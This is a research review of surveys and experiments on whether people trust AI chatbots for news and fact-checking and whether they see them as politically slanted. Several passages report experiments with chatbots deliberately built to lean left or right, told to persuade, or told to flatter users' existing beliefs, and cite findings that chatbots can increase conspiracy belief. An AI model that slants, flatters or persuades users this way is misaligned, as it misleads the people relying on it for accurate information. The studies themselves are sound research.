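People may trust chatbots because they have given up on their own media. A Reuters Institute survey in 45 countries and territories offers some support for this. Among people who get news from chatbots, 33% had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have little press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

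In those places, some people already ask chatbots whether news sources are reliable. A newspaper can't easily judge its own reliability because it has an interest in the answer. But only a tenth of people get news from chatbots, and the third of them who use chatbots to check sources make up about 3% of the public. The ranking also compares uses within the same place, so source-checking could rank high in Hungary even if few Hungarians did it. And someone who asks a chatbot about a newspaper may doubt the newspaper without trusting the chatbot much.

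If distrust of the press leads people to trust AI, trust in AI should be highest where trust in news is lowest. The 2025 survey provides a rough test of this because it measured both the same way.

| Country | Trusted the news | Trusted ChatGPT | Used generative AI weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 72% | 32% | 34% |
| Japan | 60% | 31% | 26% |
| Britain | 45% | 20% | 28% |
| United States | 36% | 27% | 36% |
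| France | 36% | 27% | 27% |
| Argentina | 31% | 37% | 51% |

Argentina fits the explanation that distrust of the press turns into trust in AI. It had the least trust in news and the most in ChatGPT, and it was the only country where people trusted ChatGPT more than the news. Denmark does not fit at all, with the most trust in news and the second most in ChatGPT. Across the six countries, the correlation between trust in news and trust in ChatGPT is 0.08, which is close to zero. Without Argentina it is 0.62, the opposite of what the explanation implies, since countries with more trust in news also had more trust in ChatGPT. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign in these results that the explanation holds generally.

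Individual users do not seem to be abandoning the press for chatbots either. The heaviest news consumers are much more likely to get news from chatbots (18%) than people who check the news once a day (7%), and only 1% of the public call a chatbot their main source of news. Use is also higher on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), which the Reuters Institute attributes to these groups' greater interest in news. Some of these people may want an alternative to journalists they dislike, but if so, this is about as common on the far left as on the far right.

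Comparing trust in AI with trust in news also requires the same question wording for both. The Digital News Report put British trust in news at 35% in early 2025, ten points below the figure in the table. It asked whether people can trust most news most of the time, whereas Simon and colleagues asked how much people trusted or distrusted the news in their country. Comparing a ChatGPT figure from one survey with a news figure from the other could create or remove a ten-point gap.

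### Self-selection, novelty and habit

Chatbot users trust chatbots much more than non-users do. This may be because people who already trust AI are more likely to try it, or because people come to trust it by using it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. If users were the most trusting people to begin with, their 44% figure would be a poor guide to how everyone else would react to a chatbot.

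Search engines show people AI answers without their choosing to use AI, so these answers help test whether self-selection explains trust among users. In the 2025 survey, 54% of people had seen an AI search answer in the past week, and half of them trusted the answers. That share is no lower than among the much smaller group who get news from chatbots, so self-selection can't fully explain users' trust. The comparison is imperfect, since some people who saw an AI answer will not have noticed it, and search answers cover recipes and opening hours as well as politics. Simon and colleagues also found that many people treat an AI answer as a first pass and check it elsewhere, especially on health or politics.

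Differences between countries were also fairly small among people who had seen AI search answers, although trust was higher in Japan and Argentina and lower in Britain. In France only 29% of people had seen one, because Google had not yet introduced its AI summaries there. Part of what looks like national scepticism about AI may therefore be a lack of contact with it, since a country's average includes guesses from people who haven't tried it, and their share varies from country to country.

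Trust might also be high because AI is new and its mistakes have not yet damaged its reputation. If so, trust should fall as use spreads beyond enthusiasts. Between 2025 and 2026, weekly use of AI systems such as ChatGPT in the original six countries rose from 34% to 51%, according to Simon, and in 2026 trust among users was still high. This is evidence against a rapid loss of trust, but a slow one is still possible, since nobody has followed the same users for several years.

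People who know more about AI seem slightly more wary of it. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of online research notes, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the nine countries between mid-August and late September 2026. The survey included a test of how much people knew about AI. Among people equally aware of AI tools, those who scored higher used and trusted the tools slightly less, apparently because they knew more about the tools' limitations. The difference was small, so teaching people more about AI would probably not change national levels of trust much.

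Habit may explain more than any of this. Tobitt quotes the Digital News Report's finding that people adopt chatbots for news faster in countries where they already rely on search engines, social media and news aggregators, and more slowly where they go straight to a publisher's website or app. South Koreans, for instance, have long read news through the search portal Naver. For someone used to getting news from a technology company, a chatbot is a smaller change than it is for a British reader of the BBC's website. Trust and use could then rise together because chatbots feel normal, whether or not people think they are fair.

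The evidence suggests that people trust AI answers because of familiarity and experience with AI more than disgust with the press, though none of it is experimental. People who trust a chatbot because it has usually been right have some reason to keep trusting it. But their experience will mostly be with uncontroversial questions, so it is weak evidence of how they would react if a chatbot contradicted their party.

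### Trust in particular chatbots

People encounter AI as specific products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or the assistant built into WhatsApp, and they may trust one company's product and not another's. Simon and colleagues asked about 13 brands in 2025. Many people had not heard of most of them, which lowers the percentages for both trust and distrust. The last two columns of the table therefore show trust and distrust only among people who had heard of the brand, calculated from the published percentages. Those percentages are rounded, so the results for little-known brands are rough.

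| Brand | Had heard of it | Trusted it | Distrusted it | Trust among those who knew it | Distrust among those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 29% | 17% | 40% | 23% |
| Google Gemini | 50% | 18% | 11% | 36% | 22% |
| Meta AI | 46% | 12% | 15% | 26% | 33% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 32% | 12% | 7% | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 4% | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| Grok | 15% | 4% | 6% | 27% | 40% |
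| Claude | 7% | 3% | 1% | about 40% | about 15% |

ChatGPT is the most trusted chatbot mainly because it is the best known. Its lead in trust over Gemini and Copilot almost disappears among people who know the brands. But more of the people who know Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok distrust them than trust them.

The survey did not ask people why they distrusted particular chatbots. DeepSeek's Chinese origin may explain its result, and Grok's may reflect its owner, Elon Musk, or the news coverage of it praising Hitler and producing antisemitic remarks. But people also distrusted Meta AI, which is made by an American company whose apps most of them use, so their distrust of it isn't explained by the product being foreign. A respondent who distrusted DeepSeek could have been thinking of censorship, data protection, or mistakes in its answers, and only censorship has much to do with neutrality. In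 the United States, people's politics also affect which chatbot they choose.

Trust varied widely by country. More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in every country except Britain, where more people distrusted than trusted most brands. In Argentina, none of the leading brands had more distrust than trust. Even DeepSeek, which only 11% of Argentinians had heard of, had trust three points ahead of distrust. The simplest explanation is that Argentinians are more favourable to AI generally, or readier to give a favourable answer, since Argentinian and Japanese respondents were more positive about AI on most of the survey's questions. DeepSeek's result may instead reflect a friendlier attitude to China.

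These figures date from mid-2025, and both the products and their reputations have changed since. ChatGPT's weekly audience in the six countries had grown from 22% to 34% by 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's notes. Trust in the less familiar brands could rise or fall as more people try them.

### Do readers think chatbots take sides?

None of the surveys so far asked whether AI answers favour anyone politically. The main evidence comes from an American experiment that three political scientists published in 2025. They wrote prompts on 30 political topics, like those ordinary users might type, and collected answers from 24 language models. They then showed people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asked them to judge the slant. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each.

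This method has readers judge bias instead of researchers. Many audits score a model's replies to a political questionnaire, which shows where the model falls on the questionnaire but not how its answers look to readers. Comparing two answers about the same policy is also easier than rating one on a scale, because people differ in what they mean by "slightly biased". However, 24 models make 276 possible pairs, so if every pair appeared equally often on every topic, each would receive only about 22 judgements per topic. The findings therefore rest on patterns across many pairs and readers, and a verdict on any one pair of models on a single topic would be much less reliable.

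Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly to the left. They rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. Many Democrats shared this view, and members of both parties and independents saw a slant on many topics.

If the hostile media effect were at work and partisans simply saw every source as biased against them, as Vallone, Ross and Lepper's students did, Democrats should have reported a lean to the right. They agreed with Republicans instead, which makes it more likely that the readers were responding to something in the text. The agreement doesn't show how large the slant was or whether it was a fault, because Americans of both parties also share an idea of where the political centre is. A Danish or Argentinian reader might place the same answer on health insurance or gun ownership elsewhere on the political spectrum.

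The researchers then prompted the models to take a neutral stance. The models gave more ambivalent answers, with more weight on both sides, and readers saw these as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. So a developer can change perceived slant with a small addition to the model's instructions, at least on topics like these.

The researchers stress that most of the topics involved conflicts between values that no evidence could resolve, and say they do not think respondents were mistaking objective facts for political bias. Their finding is therefore about neutrality on values. Americans may well see AI answers to factual questions as left-leaning, but this experiment did not test that.

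The remedy does not work for factual questions either. Ambivalence is a reasonable response to "Should the government spend more on jobs?" because informed people disagree about it. But if a user asks whether unemployment fell from 6.0% to 5.8%, an answer that gives equal weight to yes and no is false balance. Readers might still rate that answer as more neutral, especially those who wish the figure had risen. A developer who adjusted a model until readers of both parties stopped complaining could end up with one that avoids stating facts either party dislikes. According to the paper on the experiment, perceived slant is only one of several measures that companies and policymakers should use.

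The models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. It is unclear whether Americans would see the same slant now, and the experiment can't show how people in other countries would judge the answers.

### What experts in 15 countries thought of the answers

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) is the widest international comparison of judgements about AI neutrality, but the judges were experts, not members of the public. The study comes from the Media and Journalism Research Center, which studies media ownership, funding and policy. It covers two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries: Argentina, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Egypt, France, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Peru, Romania, Saudi Arabia and Spain. For example, the topics were secularism and political extremism in France, and elections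 and LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt.

Specialists on each country wrote or checked a one-paragraph description of the topic. During 2025, a second group of experts put short, neutrally worded questions to eight free chatbots in English and in local languages. Using the specialists' paragraph for orientation, they scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. "Neutrality" meant descriptive language without advocacy or partisanship, and "balance" meant fair treatment of the relevant sides without one-sided omissions.

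Chatbots generally did well on neutrality and less well on balance. These are some of the average marks by country:

| Country | Measure | Average mark out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Neutrality | 4.69 |
| Spain | Neutrality | 4.38 |
| Japan | Neutrality | 4.12 |
| Argentina, Indonesia | Neutrality | 3.75 |
| Brazil | Balance | 4.12 |
| Spain | Balance | 3.94 |
| France, India | Balance | 3.50 |
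| Peru | Balance | 3.38 |

Factuality scores were highest in Brazil and Egypt (4.38 each) and lowest in Mexico, Romania and Colombia (about 3.8). Averaged over all four measures, Grok scored highest (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10) and Perplexity (4.03). DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63) scored lowest, with Claude and Copilot apparently in between.

The experts' comments show how an answer can sound neutral and still leave something out. On French secularism, the chatbots often described the constitutional principle and mentioned "tensions" over religious symbols, but omitted the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. On French extremism, several concentrated on the far right and said less about the far left, Islamist networks or state overreach. On Romanian healthcare, they accurately described underfunding and staff shortages but mostly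 left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that made Romanians angry about it. A Romanian reader could find nothing false or partisan in such an answer and still think it was too lenient toward the government. Whether an answer seems neutral depends on what it omits as well as how it is worded, and local readers are most likely to notice the omissions.

The number of raters matters here, but the centre's web version of the study doesn't give it. Every country average that the study quotes for a single measure matches a whole number of sixteenths, rounded to two decimal places (4.69 is 75/16, 4.38 is 70/16 and 3.81 is 61/16). Eight chatbots and two topics make sixteen combinations, so each average looks like the mean of sixteen whole-number marks, one for each chatbot on each topic. If so, either a single expert gave each mark or several experts agreed on it before recording it, even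 though each mark summed up the answers to many prompts. The study credits 18 people in all, which also suggests very few raters per country.

With so few raters, comparisons between countries are weak. Different experts judged different countries, so a gap between Britain and Argentina may reflect how strict the experts were as well as how good the answers were. If the expert on Britain was about one point more generous than the expert on Argentina, that would produce the 0.94-point gap in neutrality even if the answers were equally neutral. The topics also differ, and the National Health Service is easier to describe calmly than a military dictatorship. Dragomir and colleagues attribute the national differences to the amount of good material about each country, much of it in English. Their experts' comments support this plausible explanation, but the marks alone are not enough to confirm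 it.

Comparisons between chatbots are sounder, because the same experts presumably judged all eight on the same topics. Experts gave Grok the best marks, but in the 2025 survey, 40% of the people who had heard of it distrusted it. DeepSeek and Meta AI did badly with both groups. The two studies share only four countries and asked about different things, so the contrast over Grok is only suggestive. But it fits the more general point that people judge a chatbot partly by its owner and news coverage of it, which experts try to ignore when marking a paragraph.

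The standard the experts applied is also in some doubt. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *New MJRC Study Evaluates Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights* lists respect for fundamental rights among the things they assessed, but the study's own scoring rules do not. A rater who marks answers partly by that standard is applying a value that many people share but that the governments of Egypt and Saudi Arabia interpret very differently. Supporters of those governments might well see a highly rated answer as hostile. The study did not seek raters on opposite sides of each dispute, so its results show that informed specialists found the answers fairly neutral, but not whether the parties to the disputes would.

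### What a proper cross-national test would need

No published study appears to have asked ordinary people in several countries, in a comparable way, whether AI answers to factual questions favour a side. A new study could combine the Digital News Report's range of countries, the American experiment's method and the local topics used by Dragomir and colleagues, but it would also have to deal with several problems that none of these studies has solved.

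Its questions should have answers that researchers can check, such as crime rates, budget figures or the results of court cases. Equal numbers of true answers should help the government's side and the opposition's. Otherwise, readers might see a slant only because the facts in the sample favoured one party. Each country needs questions about its own disputes, since a neutral answer about Japan's constitution would test very little in Peru. A few questions should be the same everywhere, to allow direct comparison.

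Readers should also come from the groups that are actually opposed in each country. In some countries, dividing readers into left and right is enough. In others, it would be better to use the religious or regional groups on either side of a particular dispute, or supporters and opponents of the government, for the reasons that led Pew to use that division in 2017. The sample should also include the fifth of the public who cannot place themselves politically, because they are less likely to use the established sources that a chatbot might replace.

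The study should then report each camp's views separately. Suppose readers rate an answer from −2 (strongly favours the opposition) to +2 (strongly favours the government), with 0 as neutral. In an invented country A, government supporters and opponents both give it an average of +0.2. In country B, supporters give it −1.0 and opponents +1.0. People in A come much closer to seeing the chatbot as neutral, because both camps find only a slight lean, while each camp in B believes the chatbot favours the other. Averaging the two camps hides this, because the result is +0.2 in A and 0 in B, which makes B look more neutral. A useful summary gives both the average of the two camps, which measures the perceived lean, and the difference between them, which measures the disagreement. Both camps accept a source as neutral only if both numbers are close to zero.

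Such a study would need fewer people per country than Simon and colleagues already survey. If ratings typically vary by about one point around their average, 500 people in each camp, giving one rating each, would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.18 points between the camps. That means 1,000 people per country, plus those who belong to neither camp. Showing each person several answers would make the estimate more precise.

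Comparing countries is harder than comparing political camps, because people in different countries use rating scales differently. Researchers can adjust for how harshly people in each country rate by having everyone also rate the same few invented texts, including a blatantly partisan one. Asking people to compare pairs of answers also helps, because a comparison depends less on how they use the scale. Translation is another problem, because a translator can make an answer sound milder or more official without changing any facts. Researchers would have to choose between translating one answer for every country, which keeps the content constant, and asking the model separately in each language, which reflects what real users see. The model may give different facts in different languages, so researchers who used only the second method could not tell whether differences in ratings came from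 the readers or the answers.

The researchers could also test whether AI itself makes any difference. They could show everyone the same text, but tell some readers that it came from a named chatbot, others that it came from the national statistical office or public broadcaster, and others nothing about its origin. If opposition supporters in Hungary thought the text fairer when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a state broadcaster, this would be good evidence that AI can gain acceptance where local institutions have lost it. Existing surveys can't show this, because they measure trust in chatbots and trust in news separately, without having people judge the same text.

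Fear of answering honestly, which already makes surveys about the press less reliable in countries such as Vietnam, has the least satisfactory solution of these problems. Researchers can estimate the average answer while hiding each person's own, but this requires large samples and respondents who trust that their answers are secret. People may not trust an online survey by a foreign university that much.

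As a modest start, the Digital News Report could add a question on whether AI chatbots tend to favour one side in the respondent's country, and ask the same about public broadcasters and fact-checkers. This would measure only reputation, and respondents would have different chatbot answers in mind. But it would provide the first figures on perceived neutrality for most of the 48 countries and territories in the survey.

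## Do AI corrections change the minds of people who think the AI is biased?

Corrections from human fact-checkers work less well on people who distrust the fact-checkers, but they still have some effect. Experiments on chatbots have so far found something similar, though nearly all took place in the United States, and their results differ on how much it matters if readers think a chatbot favors the other political side.

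### Chatbots built to lean left or right

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 American adults check political headlines with two chatbots, one built to lean left and the other to lean right. Both ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. The left-leaning chatbot could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect left-wing principles, and the right-leaning one had the equivalent limits and instructions. Each began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", explained it in under 300 words, and cited at least three articles from its own side's outlets. Where possible, it also had to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes.

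Participants saw a few example outlets for each chatbot, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones or Fox News and Breitbart, and a blue or red badge beside each citation. The researchers did not tell them the chatbots were slanted.

In study 1, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale. The headlines were evenly split between true and false, and between pro-Democrat and pro-Republican. Participants then checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. In study 2, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table gives the average change in trust.

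| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in study 1 | Change in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

*Political congruence* is how close a source or claim is to the reader's politics. For the chatbots, He and colleagues measured it as the number of steps, on a seven-point scale, between the reader's position and the position the reader attributed to the chatbot. This distance did not detectably affect how much trust in false headlines fell. In study 1, it did affect the change in trust in true headlines, but only for headlines far from the reader's politics. The published estimates imply that when a true headline was five steps from the reader,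 each extra step between reader and chatbot reduced the change in trust by about 0.16 points. When the headline was two steps away, the chatbot's position made almost no difference.

For example, a conservative might ask a chatbot about a true headline that is favorable to Democrats and get an answer that cites Mother Jones. This exception is small but important, because people most need an arbiter when the truth is unwelcome.

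The experiment has two weaknesses. First, readers placed the opposing chatbot further from themselves than the friendly one, but the two sets of ratings overlapped a good deal, so the experiment tested mild suspicion more than strong distrust. Second, no group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again, or from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That could inflate all the figures in the table, though it should affect the comparison between the chatbots less.

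When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates took the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose a chatbot that relied on left-leaning outlets, a larger share than the polarisation of American news would suggest. Conservatives who chose the right-leaning chatbot got slightly less accurate labels for true headlines. It labelled between 80% and 86% of them correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. After study 2, conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press somewhat less than liberals did, although the two groups had trusted them about equally at the start.

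### A warning that ChatGPT is on the other side

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment had to work out the slant for themselves, but for *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people about it directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three exchanges. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the person of the consensus among academic economists without making anything up.

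In the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen before the conversation. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and half of that group also read true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump.

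Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the one about Altman, which is 28% less than without a warning (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The general warning made almost no difference. Judging by this wording, at least, a developer can admit that a chatbot may be biased without making its corrections much less persuasive, but saying which side it favors does weaken them.

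The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning, a relative drop of more than a third.

The 28% figure may understate the effect of perceived bias. It is an average over everyone who saw the warning, including people who didn't believe it. Also, everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so the 1.20 points include any change that would have happened without the conversation. The researchers picked these people because they had expressed a misconception, and some would probably have expressed it less strongly if asked again. If that accounted for 0.20 points in every group, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.00 point without a warning and by 0.66 with one, a 34% cut.

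The experiment, however, tested more than factual correction. One of the six statements, that the federal government *should* balance its budget as a household does, is partly a question of values. The model was also instructed to persuade, so it was not impartial, and people who became more guarded were reacting sensibly.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. People who argue with a chatbot are still reading its replies, which may be one reason nearly three quarters of the persuasion remained. The warning's effect was no larger among strong partisans than among weak ones. It looked somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference could easily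 be chance.

The strongest warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions, by 0.20 standard deviations. Outside an experiment, this could matter more than the drop in persuasion, because a chatbot can't correct people who have stopped asking it questions.

### Why the two experiments differ

He and colleagues call the overall effect of a chatbot's politics negligible, while DiGiuseppe and Robison report a 28% cut. Part of this contrast comes from how the results are presented. In study 1, trust in true headlines rose more when the chatbot was on the reader's side, with a Cliff's delta of 0.11. This means that if one rating change is picked at random from each group, the one from the same-side group is larger 11 percentage points more often than the one from the opposing group. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, that is a difference of about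 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the same size as the effect of the strongest warning about ChatGPT (0.22 standard deviations).

The two experiments have conflicting results on false claims. A study by He and colleagues found that perceived distance from the chatbot did not affect how much trust in false headlines fell. In the other experiment, every belief that ChatGPT argued against was also false by economists' standards.

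The most likely explanation is that one experiment used news headlines and the other used beliefs that people already held. Most people have little invested in a headline they have just seen, but they may have believed for twenty years that imports destroy jobs and told their friends so. Corrections by human fact-checkers also had much larger effects on a newly planted claim about asylum than on existing beliefs about vaccines.

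The cues also differed. Readers can infer a slant from a list of outlets only if they know the outlets and make the connection themselves. The warning about ChatGPT was an explicit statement, just before the conversation, that its answers would be slanted, so people already had an objection to whatever came next.

A third difference is that He and colleagues' chatbots had to cite fact-checkers where they could, so even the opposing chatbot often offered evidence from outside its own political side. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention no such requirement for ChatGPT. Other research suggests that visible evidence helps most with suspicious readers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people fact-checks from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, along with the documents behind each verdict. Participants overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful information.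 Those who trusted the system less tended to rely more on the documents, while those who trusted it more tended to rely on its explanations. However, participants could open the documents with a click inside the experiment, and in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

If corrections persuade mainly through evidence, it should matter less who delivers them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* supports this. In that experiment, 955 people argued with a language model about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief. The researchers told some of them that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert, and the conversations reduced belief equally well in both groups. But neither description gave the model a political leaning, so the result doesn't contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

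Evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because verdicts given without evidence also influence people. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people rated the accuracy of political headlines that carried ChatGPT labels ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate". The published statistics imply that the labels accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain. Differences in how people of different politics reacted to the labels accounted for less than 1%. Readers seem to have accepted ChatGPT's verdict when they had nothing else to judge by.

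Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would separate these explanations. In it, researchers would give participants the same warning before showing them new headlines and before discussing their long-held beliefs, and would vary whether the replies include outside evidence.

### What happens when the chatbot is wrong

Readers who accept a chatbot's right verdicts may accept its wrong ones too. In He and colleagues' studies, when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot called it true. Wrong verdicts on false headlines did less harm, possibly because readers already had some doubts about those headlines. "Unverifiable" verdicts reduced trust in false headlines in both studies, and in study 1 they lowered trust in true ones by 0.63 points. In study 2 they raised trust in true headlines, but this may be noise, since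 the chatbots gave correct verdicts at least 80% of the time and few verdicts were "Unverifiable".

A short calculation shows how much depends on accuracy. Take the average changes from study 1, leave out the "Unverifiable" verdicts, and suppose that the chatbot is right 90% of the time. The mean change in trust is then:

- True headlines: 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × (−0.96) = +0.74
- False headlines: 0.9 × (−0.78) + 0.1 × 0.45 = −0.66

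The gap in trust between true and false headlines widens by 1.40 points. If the chatbot is right only 60% of the time:

- True headlines: 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × (−0.96) = +0.17
- False headlines: 0.6 × (−0.78) + 0.4 × 0.45 = −0.29

The gap now widens by only 0.46 points, so cutting accuracy by a third has cut the benefit by two thirds. At about 51% accuracy, trust in true headlines would not rise, and below about 45% the chatbot would make readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

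The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate chatbot. They might notice the errors and start to discount its verdicts, though probably not after just a few headlines. The experiment's wrong verdicts were also on particular headlines, perhaps the hardest to judge, so people might react differently to errors on easier ones.

The same arithmetic applies to factual neutrality. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time about headlines that favour one party and 60% of the time about headlines that favour the other, true headlines would gain 0.74 points of trust when they favoured the first party and 0.17 when they favoured the second. The chatbot might sound equally polite and balanced in both cases, and readers could not see the difference from a single answer.

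Low accuracy probably also explains an older result that seems to contradict these findings. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested fact-checks from ChatGPT. He and colleagues report that these did not necessarily improve people's ability to judge headlines, and that ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true. That version of ChatGPT had no live web search, and participants saw screenshots instead of having a conversation. Much better models have since replaced it, so the study is more useful as a warning about inaccurate chatbots than as evidence about current ones.

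### Grok and Perplexity on X

Outside experiments, people choose their own chatbot and see its name. On the social network X, users can tag Grok or the AI search service Perplexity and ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

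Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. He et al. saw the same kind of sorting when they let people choose. This sorting matters on X because the two bots often gave different answers. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. If Republicans asked only Grok and Democrats asked only Perplexity, they would get opposite verdicts on about one in seven of these posts.

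Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. These figures can't serve as accuracy rates in the calculation above, because the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so the bot's weaker performance may have had as much to do with how X set it up as with the model.

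Both bots were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have shown the same pattern. Rival companies built the two bots, and Republicans prefer one of them, so the imbalance is harder to blame on one developer's politics. However, the two models probably learned from much of the same text.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the bots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. A chatbot's name can therefore have a similar effect to DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning if people already associate the name with a side. Perplexity may lose its advantage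 if politicians start paying attention to it.

The bots may also be displacing other corrections. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes, which lets X's users attach corrections to posts. In the three months after Grok's arrival, requests for notes, notes written, ratings and the number of contributors all fell below the levels Zhou and Hou projected from the previous three months' trend. Something else may have changed at the same time, so the declines suggest displacement but don't prove it.

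### Chatbots and search engines in Britain

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, so search is a fairer comparison than no information. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in Britain in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, a study led by the government's AI Security Institute. They asked 1,147 people to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a search engine, and the others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, all from around 2024. Before and after the research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

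Researching a topic increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, about equally whether people used a chatbot or search. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02. The plausible range for that second figure is −0.09 to 0.13, wider than the ±0.05 the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective, so "no detectable difference" is a safer reading than the equality in the title. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, about two minutes sooner than search users.

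After researching a topic with a chatbot or a search engine, participants agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, and the shift was the same size with both tools. A leftward shift among chatbot users therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot leans left. The information available on these four topics may favour progressive views, or the British web may be slanted. This experiment can't distinguish between those explanations.

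In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed people's beliefs in true or false statements detectably more than ordinary GPT-4o did. Slanted chatbots could still be harmful. He and colleagues cite later work in which chatbots increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it.

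Luettgau and colleagues did not test whether distrust weakens the effect, but their survey just after the July 2024 British election suggests that distrust was fairly limited. Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 62% thought the chatbots were politically neutral. The other 38% disagreed about which way the chatbots leaned, whereas Americans of both parties mostly saw a lean to the left. The wider British public may be more suspicious than these respondents, who had chosen to use chatbots for politics.

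### Experiments in Asia

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment outside the West. It tested a fact-checking chatbot, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, in the United States, India and Singapore between October 2024 and February 2025. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions. Some got no correction, some got links to sources, some got a written explanation, and some talked to the chatbot, which led them through five checking steps before giving a verdict.

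All three kinds of correction made people slightly less willing to share the false items, but only the chatbot measurably improved their judgement, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. That gain is less than a tenth of the changes that He and colleagues found, partly because this study used a control group that saw no correction, which removes any change that would have happened anyway. The chatbot was also older and slower, and some users complained that it repeated itself.

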